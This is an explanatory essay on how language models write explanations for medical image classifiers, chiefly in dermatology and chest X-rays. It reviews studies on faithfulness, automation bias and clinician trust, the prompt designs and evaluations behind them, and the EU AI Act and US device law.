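# Large language models as explainers of medical image AI: how fluent explanations affect clinicians and patients

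## How a language model comes to explain a medical image diagnosis

Medical image AI is software that takes a picture of part of the body, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the skin, and returns a diagnosis. It is usually built around an image classifier, a model trained on thousands of pictures with known diagnoses. The classifier assigns one of those diagnoses to a new picture, along with a confidence score, but gives no reasons. Researchers in a field called explainable AI try to supply them. They long relied mainly on visual aids and have lately turned to multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text and answer in text. Given a photograph and a diagnosis, such a model will produce a short, readable list of reasons.

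The list of reasons reads well whether or not the diagnosis is right. It also may not describe how the classifier reached the diagnosis, because the explainer, the language model that writes the reasons, is often a separate model with no access to the classifier's workings. Doctors and patients still have to decide how much to trust the text, and that depends first on how it was produced.

### One mole, four kinds of advice

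Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, built classifiers for skin photographs and showed their output in four forms to 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in August 2026. The classifier gave the label "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer, to one photograph of a dysplastic nevus, which is a benign mole irregular enough to resemble melanoma.

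To reach that label, the classifier cuts the photograph into squares 32 pixels wide, converts them through many layers of arithmetic into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and uses the embedding to compute a score for each of two labels, melanoma and nevus. None of these steps produces a statement about borders or colours, or anything else a dermatologist would recognise as reasoning. The classifier still works fairly well. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and its accuracy on nevi, was 0.850. If the two kinds are equally common, it gets about 15 in every 100 images wrong, and the dysplastic nevus is one of those errors.

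The simplest option, label-only advice, shows the user just the label "melanoma" and the confidence score. The score gives some idea of how strongly the classifier favoured one label over the other, but a score of 0.9 means "right nine times in ten" only if somebody has checked the scores against outcomes. The user must still look at the mole, remember the warning signs and decide. Xu and colleagues taught their lay participants those signs beforehand as the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a large diameter and evolution (change over time). A single photograph cannot show evolution, and it shows diameter only if something in the frame gives the scale.

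A heatmap adds a coloured overlay that marks the regions with most influence on the label. A common way to make one is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. The method takes a late layer of the classifier, in which the picture exists as a stack of small grids $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each responding to some pattern. For each grid it calculates how much the melanoma score $y$ would rise if the grid's values rose slightly, averages this over the $Z$ cells of the grid to get a weight, and adds up the weighted grids, keeping only what is positive:

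$$\text{heatmap} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Suppose the overlay shows a red patch on the lower left edge of the mole. This tells the user where to look, but the red could reflect a ragged outline, darker pigment or a hair lying across the skin, and the overlay would look the same in each case. The user still has to work out which feature mattered, and a lay person may not be able to.

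Similar-image retrieval leaves the user to work out how the images are alike and whether the likeness matters. Xu and colleagues compared the mole's embedding with those of the training images and displayed three close matches, two from patients with the same skin tone and one from a patient with the opposite skin tone. The matches all carry the label that the classifier predicted, so if the classifier mistakes a benign mole for melanoma, the patient sees three actual melanomas next to it. Some benign moles in the training set may have been just as close, but the display leaves them out.

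The fourth form is text. For the dysplastic nevus, the explainer's list included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The user has almost nothing left to work out, because the text identifies the feature in the vocabulary of the rule the user has just learned.

That line is visually grounded if the two halves in the photograph really differ, faithful if asymmetry contributed to the classifier's output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It can easily have some of these properties without the others. A dysplastic nevus may well be asymmetric, which would make the line grounded, and almost anybody would find it plausible, but the classifier might have responded to the colour of the surrounding skin. A lay reader can judge only plausibility. Judging grounding takes a trained eye and the photograph. Faithfulness is a fact about the classifier, so examining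 the photograph can't establish it.

Automation bias is accepting an AI's diagnosis, such as "melanoma", without properly checking the photograph. Deference is following the AI's diagnosis whether it is right or wrong. Experimenters cannot detect deference from a single case, because a careful reader may also agree with the AI, so they include some wrong diagnoses. In this study, each lay participant saw twelve images, ten with correct predictions and two with incorrect ones. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who is 80 per cent sure of each answer in a series should get about 80 per cent of them right.

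The order of work also matters. In the human-first version of the experiment, participants made their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. In the AI-first version, they saw the photograph and the advice together, gave a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. The researchers added this second step so that both groups would make the same number of decisions.

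### Reasons written for a label that is already fixed

There are three ways to produce the text. In the first, the explainer receives the image and the classifier's label and writes reasons for the label. Xu and colleagues did this with GPT-4V, the image-reading version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and published their prompts, so readers can see exactly what the explainer received.

The prompt for lay readers presents a skin image "that is diagnosed as" whatever label the classifier chose, and instructs the model to explain this diagnosis in terms a lay person can follow. The model must base its reasons on this particular image, not on general criteria. It must follow the ABCDE rule, but omit any letter without visual evidence and include only criteria of which it is certain. It must answer only in bullet points. The prompt also forbids the model to refuse and instructs it to set ethical concerns aside,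 on the grounds that nobody will use the answer as medical advice. The version for physicians is nearly the same, but calls for an explanation suited to a medical expert with basic knowledge of dermatology. It also introduces the image as one "diagnosed with certain inflammatory diseases", which is odd because one of the four conditions at the centre of the physicians' task, cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, is a cancer.

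These prompts omit the classifier's confidence score, heatmap, embedding and second-ranked label. The lay prompt does not even mention that a classifier made the diagnosis. If Xu and colleagues had replaced their classifier with a coin toss, GPT-4V would have received an identical prompt whenever the coin landed on the classifier's label. GPT-4V's explanation therefore cannot carry any information about the classifier beyond that label. It can match the classifier's actual grounds only by coincidence, where both models happen to respond to the same visible feature. Researchers have since tested directly whether such text can ever count as faithful.

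The explainer receives no information about the classifier's accuracy. The melanoma classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.850. For the physicians' harder task, the researchers used two classifiers in sequence. The first picked out the four main conditions, with a balanced accuracy of 0.478, and when it returned "other", the second chose among thirty more, with a balanced accuracy of 0.141. The researchers then selected the images so that physicians would see a correct prediction about 79 per cent of the time. A label from the weakest of these classifiers enters the prompt in the same form as a label from a strong one, and the explainer writes the same sort of bullet points under it.

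The prompts also leave no obvious way to disagree with the diagnosis. If GPT-4V's own reading of the photograph pointed to a nevus, an answer limited to reasons for "melanoma" would leave that out. The instruction to list only criteria that are certain does allow a shorter list, but even a very short one would be a faint signal that only an attentive reader might notice. The researchers had a sound experimental reason for this design, though it would not justify a company building a product the same way. They wanted every group of participants to receive the same diagnoses, right and wrong, so that any difference in behaviour would come from the form of the explanation. An explainer free to object would have spoiled that comparison.

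### Turning a technical explanation into prose

A second arrangement gives the language model some information about how the classifier works. Software first produces a technical explanation, such as a heatmap or a set of scores, and the language model then puts it into words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) argue in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* that when a language model explains another model directly, its account is not faithful to that model because nothing ties it to established measures of what influenced the output. Translating a technical explanation into words is supposed to keep the rigour of the technical method and make it readable. In their experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than GPT-4V, read finished charts and saliency maps (another name for heatmaps) with some background on each, and wrote explanations for 128 participants. The experiment measured how well participants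 felt they understood the system and how far they trusted it, neither of which shows that the translation was accurate.

*LangXAI* (Nguyen, Clement and colleagues, 2024) is an early and simple example of the method. The user uploads an image and chooses a task, and a standard vision model makes a prediction. The user then picks the predicted class and a heatmap method, and the software draws the heatmap. GPT-4 Vision receives the original image, the heatmap and the prediction. Following a structured prompt, it goes through them in order, first identifying the areas the vision model focused on and then comparing those areas with the prediction.

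GPT-4 Vision also receives a fourth input, the true label. In the last step of the prompt, it compares this label with the prediction to judge how reliable the prediction is and whether the background or another object caused confusion. That may help a developer reviewing past errors, but it can't help with the mole, because nobody would need a classifier if the true label were already known.

The evaluation is also limited. A single expert wrote reference explanations for five samples per task, and the researchers measured how closely GPT-4 Vision's text resembled them. The images came from general collections and a set of aerial pictures of power lines, and none were medical. The classification task scored 0.93 on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, and 0.30 on BLEU, which counts shared wording. Both scores measure how closely the text resembles what an expert would write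 on seeing the same heatmap. That has some value, but the expert also has to guess what about the red area mattered.

In the mole example, the explainer receives the photograph with a red patch over the lower left edge and writes that the classifier concentrated on the irregular border there. Only the location comes from the classifier, through Grad-CAM. The explainer added "irregular", most likely based on the photograph and what a melanoma would show at that spot. The explanation is therefore at best partly faithful to the classifier, and the reader cannot tell which part is. Its faithfulness also depends on the heatmap representing the classifier well and on the language model reading the colours correctly.

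One response is to give the explainer properties instead of locations. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation*, do so for images taken through a dermatoscope, the lighted magnifier that dermatologists use. Their system first traces the outline of the lesion. It then measures the first three letters of the ABCD rule, leaving out the fourth, which in their version stands for differential structure, because they lacked sufficiently detailed expert annotations. Asymmetry is

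$$A = \frac{\sum \lvert I(x,y) - I_{\text{mirror}}(x,y)\rvert}{\sum M(x,y)}$$

where $I$ is the value of each pixel, $I_{\text{mirror}}$ is the value at the same place in the mirrored image and $M$ marks the pixels inside the lesion. In words, fold the lesion over and take the average difference between the halves. (Uneven lighting would presumably raise this number as well as uneven shape.) The border score is the average curvature of the outline, that is, how sharply it turns per unit of length. Such an average picks up jaggedness only if one ignores the direction of each turn, because the turns around any closed outline otherwise add up to one full circle, however ragged it is. Colour variation is the standard deviation of hue, saturation and brightness across the lesion.

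The system sorts these measurements into five levels of severity. In parallel, a model called CLIP, which scores how well a phrase matches an image, picks the best-fitting descriptions from a fixed vocabulary such as "blue-gray areas" or "satellite lesions". The measurements and phrases go into a prompt, which DeepSeek, a language model, uses to write the report.

In an example report published by Zheng and colleagues, the diagnosis is suspicion of melanoma. The report gives an asymmetry score of 11.69, which it calls severe and a strong sign of malignancy, and describes the border as highly irregular. Hue variation is minimal, which if anything points away from melanoma, but the report adds that low hue variation does not exclude malignancy. This is medically correct, but it also shows how easily a written explanation can make room for a finding that does not fit the diagnosis. The report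 also lists ulceration and satellite lesions, which are small growths near the main one that may mean the cancer has spread. These are the most serious findings in the report, yet they were included because CLIP ranked the phrases highly, not because they were measured. Zheng and colleagues publish no separate test of how often such matches are right.

When the researchers removed DeepSeek, only a list of numbers and phrases remained. The language model supplies the sentences and the medical significance of each item.

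The explanation has more to do with the diagnosis than in the first arrangement, but less than the report suggests. The system trains its image embeddings to lie close to embeddings of the same lesion's measurements, and the final classifier works on these adjusted image embeddings, so asymmetry, border and colour influence its input. The classifier never uses the measurements themselves, though, and a lesion with an asymmetry of 11.69 may have received its label for some other reason. Alignment also seems to reduce accuracy slightly, from 94.26 per cent for the plain image model to 92.79 per cent.

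Three dermatologists each reviewed one report on the whole system and five on individual lesions. On average, they rated the interpretability of the system's decisions 4.60 out of 5, agreement with clinical judgement 4.18, and clinical usefulness 4.00. This is a very small sample. A dermatologist who reads that a lesion is asymmetric can check the lesion but can't see how the classifier reached its decision, so the 4.60 probably reflects only how plausible the explanations seemed.

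### One model that both diagnoses and explains

Using one model to both classify an image and explain the result seems to close the gap between classifier and explainer. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) present such a system in *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities*. The system takes a photograph and returns a report containing image findings, diagnostic reasoning and a final diagnosis.

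The system is built around an existing language model with reasoning ability, which the researchers left unchanged. They trained a smaller add-on to supply it with better visual information. The add-on learned partly by imitating PanDerm, a specialist model for skin images, so that it would pick up fine details that a general image reader misses. It also contains eight sub-networks, or "experts", and a switching mechanism that combines visual features with information about skin tone to decide which experts to use. This design is meant to counter the tendency of such systems to do worse on darker skin.

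A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each new piece depends on the image and all the text so far. If SkinGPT-R1 writes "asymmetric lesion with an irregular border" under findings, those words are among the inputs to the diagnosis that follows. The stated reasons can therefore influence the diagnosis, which was impossible when GPT-4V received a finished label. Researchers call this kind of text a chain of thought.

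The architecture does not guarantee that the system reaches a diagnosis by verifiable logical deduction instead of opaque correlation, although Shen and colleagues claim it does.

 

The model has access to the image at every step, so image features may determine the diagnosis regardless of what the findings section contains. Establishing whether the written reasoning drives the diagnosis requires a test, such as altering the findings and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

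If the single model misreads the photograph, the same error can pass into both the findings and the diagnosis, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right. The three-part report also contains no confidence score, so the reader lacks even the crude warning that label-only advice can give.

SkinGPT-R1 reached 82.5 per cent accuracy on a test with forty skin conditions, many of them rare. Shen and colleagues report in one passage that it beat the leading general models by 19.3 points, and in another that it beat one of them, Qwen2.5-VL, by 11 points. The two figures are hard to reconcile. Accuracy was lower on other collections, at 69.3 per cent on SkinCon, 48.4 per cent on Derm7pt and 42.4 per cent on PAD-UFES-20, which includes patient details as well as images. The model writes a full set of findings and reasoning for every case, including the ones it gets wrong, which were more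 than half of those in Derm7pt and PAD-UFES-20.

Five dermatologists rated the reports on 1,000 cases, balanced across skin tones, without knowing the reports' origin. The average rating was 3.6 out of 5, with 3.8 for safety, 3.6 for the coherence of the reasoning and 3.5 for the precision of the descriptions. This is a much stronger test than having three people read six reports. Scores were higher on two automated measures that the group had developed earlier, at 4.3 and 4.1, which is some reason to prefer the dermatologists' ratings.

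### Where people meet such tools

The systems described so far are research systems. Xu and colleagues made their explanations for an experiment, and Zheng and colleagues list prospective clinical studies as future work. The systems that doctors and patients actually use are less well documented.

Xu and colleagues mention two devices for clinicians that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, Nevisense and DermaSensor. Neither is an example of the arrangements above, because neither judges an ordinary photograph. Nevisense measures the electrical impedance of the skin, and DermaSensor measures how the lesion scatters light. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for MIT News, Zewe writes that several FDA-approved interfaces help clinicians identify skin conditions in medical images, and that such tools often add an explanation.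 Zewe names no product and does not claim that any approved device uses a language model to produce the explanation.

Xu and colleagues cite Google Lens, a consumer tool that searches by photograph, as an example of how people try to diagnose their own skin conditions. According to Zewe, AI-powered search engines that predict skin diseases for non-experts often use language models to explain the prediction in simpler terms. The user sees a diagnosis with a paragraph of reasons under it, but can't tell from the display whether the paragraph came from the model that made the diagnosis, from a translated heatmap, or from a model that received only the label.

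People can also get a diagnosis explained by a general chatbot, without a special medical product. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's biomedical informatics department at Columbia, describes people who use the same chatbot to draft an email and to evaluate a skin lesion. When someone uploads a photograph and asks what it shows, one model provides both the diagnosis and the reasons, as in the third arrangement. If they have already read "melanoma" elsewhere and ask why the photograph shows a melanoma, they have supplied the label, as the prompt did for GPT-4V in the experiment. The chatbot can still reject the label, which GPT-4V's prompt did not allow.

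## The case for written explanations, and the first objections

Much of the case for written explanations rests on a weakness of heatmaps, which show where a classifier found something but not what it found. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this the interpretability gap and say it leaves room for confirmation bias. A dermatologist who finds an irregular border under the heatmap's red patch will assume that the classifier responded to the border. If the patch covers nothing of medical interest, she has no basis for guessing what the classifier responded to.

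Heatmaps have practical faults too. The two dermatologists who advised Chanda and colleagues found that the colours hid the lesion and had to keep switching back to the plain photograph. In Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, Rajpurkar, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, warns that heatmaps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". Some clinics were already using them as a quality check on software that reads chest X-rays.

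A sentence such as "the border is irregular" at least names the feature, in much the same words doctors use to justify diagnoses to each other. The doctor, who remains responsible for the diagnosis, can look at the border and disagree, whereas "melanoma, 0.9" gives the doctor no feature to check. Patients can also follow the sentence if someone has taught them what an irregular border looks like.

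Language models also seem to address one of the older objections to explainable AI, that existing methods could not serve engineers, doctors and patients alike. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, reports the complaint that an explanation fit for an engineer gives a doctor little insight, while one simple enough for a patient is of little use to the doctor. Xu and colleagues got GPT-4V to write separate lay and expert versions by changing a few lines of the prompt.

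### Readers feel that they understand

Truss and colleagues recruited their 128 participants online in August 2026. Each participant saw seven scenarios twice, once with only a chart or heatmap and once with GPT-5.6 Sol's text beside it. The order of the two versions was random. After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction.

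With the text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated gains of 0.35 and 0.26 points. Understanding rose in all seven scenarios and, as advocates of plain language would hope, rose most among people who seldom used explanation tools. An earlier group of 63 people, who read texts by the older GPT-4o, gained slightly more (0.43 points in understanding and 0.30 in trust).

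Two of the seven scenarios were medical, one about the risk of a heart attack and the other about the risk of death. In both, the model's input was a table of data. The only image in the experiment was a photograph of a circuit board with a heatmap over a suspected defect, so the results apply to medical images only by analogy.

Participants never had to answer a question about the model or catch a mistaken prediction, so nobody knows whether their understanding became more accurate or whether they trusted the predictions that deserved it. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text may create an illusion of understanding. People whose understanding rose also tended to trust more, but this is equally consistent with a real gain and an illusion. Although each text had six parts, participants spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages that included one, a difference that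 could be due to chance. They may have needed less time on the chart, or many of them may have skimmed the text.

The circuit-board text raises another doubt. The researchers prompted GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any relevant accuracy improvements, and the text ended with an earlier study's finding that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. This may be a good reason to trust the tool, but it is more an endorsement than an explanation of the prediction on the screen. The same scenario produced the largest gain in understanding, at 0.53 points, and one of the two largest gains in trust.

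Written explanations may still improve decisions. In one experiment, radiologists diagnosed more accurately with step-by-step written reasoning, and Xu and colleagues measured lay users' accuracy directly. Trust ratings cannot show whether explanations improve decisions, and Truss and colleagues themselves recommend error-detection tasks and measures of actual reliance for high-stakes uses.

### Which formats doctors prefer

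In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 people with medical training about explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses. They describe the participants as physicians, though 15 per cent were medical students and only 12 per cent specialised in radiology. Of the participants, 88 per cent agreed that it was important for AI to explain its diagnosis.

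The participants compared a heatmap, a bounding box (a plain rectangle around the suspected disease), a written report in the style of a radiologist, a conversation with a chatbot, and the four pairings of a visual with a textual format. They rated each from 1 to 5, along with no explanation at all. These are the average scores for the single formats and the best pairing:

| Format | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
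|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Bounding box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The heatmap scored lower than no explanation on every question except completeness. The box and report together scored highest on all four questions, which makes sense because the box shows where the finding is and the report describes it. Wagner and Schlippe suggest that the report scored well for completeness partly because radiologists are familiar with its format.

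Half the AI diagnoses in the survey were wrong, one for each format, and across all formats 50 per cent of participants trusted the wrong ones. Even with the combination participants liked best, 32 per cent of their own diagnoses were wrong and another 20 per cent partly wrong. Participants made the most wrong diagnoses with the heatmap, but the survey is weak evidence about which format is safest, because it had so few participants and the formats seem to have been tested on different X-rays, some of which may have been harder than others.

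One published example shows both the promise of written explanations and how closely they must be read. The AI's diagnosis is atelectasis, a collapse of lung tissue, but the report describes a small pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, and otherwise clear lungs. A doctor who compares the two should notice that they don't match, a clue that a heatmap would not have provided. The mismatch could appear only because the report, unlike GPT-4V's bullet points, didn't have to agree with the diagnosis.

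### Reasons in a dermatologist's vocabulary

Two experiments on melanoma come closer to showing whether stated reasons lead to better diagnoses, although no language model wrote the reasons. For the first, Chanda and colleagues listed features that dermatologists use to tell melanomas from nevi, such as "grey patterns" or black dots at the edge of the lesion. Fourteen dermatologists marked these features on 3,611 images, and the researchers trained a classifier to detect them. The system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features.

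The stated features are therefore the actual basis of the diagnosis, which was not true of GPT-4V's bullet points. It is still unclear how the network recognises a grey pattern. Users saw the name of each feature, an outline of where the system had detected it, and a note on whether the evidence was strong.

A group of 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, judged the same 15 images in three rounds at least two weeks apart. Their average balanced accuracy was 66.2 per cent when they worked alone, 72.3 per cent with the AI's label, and 73.2 per cent with the label and the explanation. Chance alone would produce a gain at least as large as the last one about a third of the time. Although the explanations improved accuracy little, if at all, they clearly raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, by 12 per cent, and their trust in the AI's, by 18 per cent.

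The clinicians also followed the AI slightly more often once it gave reasons, in 79.5 per cent of cases compared with 77.1 per cent. On the images that the AI got wrong, their agreement with it rose from 63.0 to 67.9 per cent. That second rise could be chance, but agreement should ideally have fallen. The clinicians' trust also barely varied with the strength of the evidence described in the notes, averaging 6.95 out of 10 when the system had strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it had strong evidence for none.

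A less prominent result suggests that checking a stated reason may not be simple for a doctor. In the first round, the clinicians picked the features behind their own diagnoses from the same list. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical choices), two clinicians looking at the same lesion scored 0.28 on average, and the AI and a clinician scored 0.27. The AI agreed with clinicians about as much as they agreed with each other, which Chanda and colleagues take as a sign that it reasons much as clinicians do. But the clinicians agreed so little that a doctor who rejects one of the AI's reasons might also have rejected a colleague's. *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 review, likewise notes that there may be no ground truth on which health professionals agree.

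In the second experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists judged 16 images twice while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Balanced accuracy was 79.9 per cent with the label alone and 82.7 per cent with the explanation, and this time the difference was statistically significant. The gain amounts to a little under half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye tracker instead of a webcam, accuracy rose from 84.0 to 86.3 per cent, which was not significant in a group that small.

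The dermatologists always received the explanations in the second round, for images they had already seen, so some of the gain may come from practice. Chanda and colleagues point to evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, but people can get better at a task without remembering the examples.

The eye tracking at least suggests that the dermatologists kept examining the cases themselves. With explanations on screen, their eyes came to rest an average of 16.7 times per case when they agreed with the AI and 22.7 times when they disagreed. Both figures were higher than with the label alone.

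Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons why the second experiment succeeded where the first did not. The classifier was more accurate, the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, and the screen showed only the reason the system rated most certain. The researchers also gave the system separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features to make it more accurate, so finding two melanoma features no longer settled the diagnosis. This is awkward for the theory behind the project, because dermatologists gained more from reasons that were less closely connected to the diagnosis. The experiments differed in too many other ways to show whether this change helped or hurt, but faithfulness evidently did not produce the better result.

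Both experiments offer only limited encouragement for language models. Every reason came from a list that dermatologists had approved, and the researchers had trained the system on expert annotations of each feature. A language model can name any feature, and usually nobody has measured how often it is right.

### Validating the model instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, object to explainable AI in general. Its advocates had promised that explanations would earn health workers' trust and make AI decisions transparent. Ghassemi and colleagues describe how explanation methods fail and how those failures cause problems in decisions about individual patients. They recommend that developers instead validate their models rigorously, both internally, on held-back data from the original source, and externally,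 on data from elsewhere. They consider validation a more direct way to the same goals, and they caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

The 2025 melanoma system illustrates their point. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5 per cent on the internal test and 76.9 per cent on images from a clinic that contributed no training data. A hospital would want to know about this drop of nearly ten percentage points, but reading individual explanations would not reveal it, because they look much the same in both tests.

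Babic, Gerke and colleagues made a parallel objection in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, 2021). They criticize after-the-fact explanations, in which a second model accounts for the output of a black box that nobody can interpret. They argue that the black box still makes the decisions, while users wrongly believe they understand it. They call this "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. The objection largely doesn't apply to the first melanoma system, because its features did decide the diagnosis, but it does apply to a language model that receives a finished label.

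*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) grants that some of the concerns are valid but still defends the use of explainable AI in clinical practice. The 2025 review records a reply to the objection that any readable explanation must grossly simplify a model with millions of parameters. The reply is that the ideal gas law is also a gross simplification, yet scientists accept it as a genuine explanation of how gases behave. This is reasonable but incomplete, because the gas law earned that acceptance by predicting what gases do. If "irregular border" explains a melanoma label in the same sense, then smoothing the border in the photograph should lower the melanoma score. Few of those who produce such explanations run this test.

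Chanda and colleagues agree that thorough validation matters, but argue that users also need an interpretable system to justify their trust in it. This argument is strongest for single cases, because validation only gives an overall accuracy rate. If a classifier is right about 80 moles in 100, the doctor still doesn't know whether it is wrong about the mole in front of her. A stated reason might help, but only if the reasons given for wrong diagnoses look different from those given for right ones, for example because they mention things that are visibly absent from the picture. Otherwise the doctor reads a convincing list in both cases and still can't tell whether the diagnosis is wrong. The first melanoma experiment doesn't support the hope that reasons help in this way, and *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to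 recognise.

The bioethicist Alex John London also questions the demand for explanations. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, he argues that well-supported accuracy matters most in medical AI, because doctors often cannot say how or why a treatment works and their patients are no worse off for it. The article responds that procedural fairness requires explanations when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. That seems right for a patient who has lost a place in a queue and may want to contest the decision, but a patient with a suspicious mole mainly needs a correct diagnosis.

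### What the law requires

Article 22, the main rule on automated decisions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Software that only advises a doctor will usually fall outside it. Chanda and colleagues therefore overstate the regulation's reach when they write that it requires all algorithm-based decisions to be interpretable by end users.

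The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, matters more here. It classes AI systems as high-risk by two routes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, and AI in a product that needs an independent assessment under one of those laws is also high-risk. The Act as adopted in 2024 covers medical devices through Annex I, and most software that diagnoses from images needs such an assessment.

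Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers, such as hospitals, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, any capabilities that help explain the output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. Neither article requires a written reason for every diagnosis. If anything, a fluent text that made doctors less likely to check the image would undermine the oversight that Article 14 requires.

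Article 86 gives individuals a right to have the deployer explain the part AI played in a decision and the decision's main elements. But it applies only to systems listed in Annex III. These include systems that assess eligibility for public health care or priority in an emergency, so the right could help someone assessed in either way. It does not cover an ordinary diagnostic device that has misread a mole.

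The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind the makers of such devices. They were due to apply from August 2027 to Annex I products, the group in which the original Act placed medical devices, until the EU amended the Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

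US law gives some software makers a more direct incentive to show their software's reasoning, but not makers of image classifiers. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must serve health professionals and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on it. The exemption does not cover software intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image. A melanoma classifier therefore remains a device however clearly it explains its reasons, and a language model that reads the photograph to write those reasons would presumably count as analysing it too. An app for patients is also ineligible because its users are not health professionals.

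## Explanations written to fit a diagnosis already made

GPT-4V would have received the same prompt from a coin toss as from the classifier that Xu and colleagues built, as long as both came up with "melanoma". A little notation turns this into a general argument. Call the classifier $f$, the photograph $x$ and the label $y$, so that $f(x) = y$. The explainer $g$ takes the photograph and the label and returns a text $e$:

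$$e = g(x, y)$$

Suppose that two classifiers, $f_1$ and $f_2$, both label a photograph "melanoma". $f_1$ responds to the ragged outline of the mole. $f_2$ responds to a ruler lying beside it, because doctors often lay a ruler next to a mole that already worries them, and so rulers and melanomas tended to appear together in its training pictures. The explainer receives the same photograph and the same label in both cases:

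$$f_1(x) = f_2(x) = y \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_1 = g(x, y) = e_2$$

An explanation that names the border is then right about $f_1$ and wrong about $f_2$, and the reader can't tell which is in use. A language model's wording may vary from one run to the next, but that variation doesn't depend on the classifier either.

*Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, gives the danger of such artefacts as a main reason for wanting explanations, because clinicians need to know whether a model is responding to the lesion or to something irrelevant in the picture. A text of the form $g(x, y)$ cannot show this. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V could not even have mentioned a ruler as a reason, because the prompt confined it to the ABCDE criteria.

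A balanced accuracy of 0.850 gives some reason to think that a classifier uses the lesion, and that a list of lesion features will therefore usually be about right. That reason would be just as strong if nobody had written an explanation. It is also weaker than it looks, because a classifier that relies on rulers in the images may score well on any test set in which doctors used rulers in the same way.

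### How far the other designs escape

If software passes a heatmap $h$ to the explainer, the formula becomes $e = g(x, y, h(f, x))$, and the classifier influences the text through both $y$ and the heatmap. The heatmap for $f_1$ should show a patch on the edge of the mole, and the one for $f_2$ a patch on the ruler, which could reveal that $f_2$ relied on the ruler. But the heatmaps won't distinguish two classifiers that respond to the same area for different reasons, as might happen if one responded to the ragged edge and the other to dark pigment along it. The 2026 review adds that Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions instead of precise structures, and that saliency maps can change substantially after small changes to the picture.

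The melanoma reports of Zheng and colleagues include measurements, but they still depend only on the photograph $x$ and the label $y$. The measurements and phrases, $m(x)$, all come from the photograph, so the report is $g(x, y, m(x))$. Another classifier that gave the photograph the same label would get the same report.

A chest X-ray system built by Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, comes closer. Its text generator receives both the predicted label and the internal image features from which the classifier computed it, so two classifiers with different internal features could lead to different texts. However, the generator was trained on sentences from radiologists' routine reports. Training therefore rewarded it for text that resembled what a radiologist would write about such an X-ray, rather than for recording what led to the label. Kayser and colleagues had radiologists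 rate the explanations for clinical correctness, which they explicitly distinguish from faithfulness.

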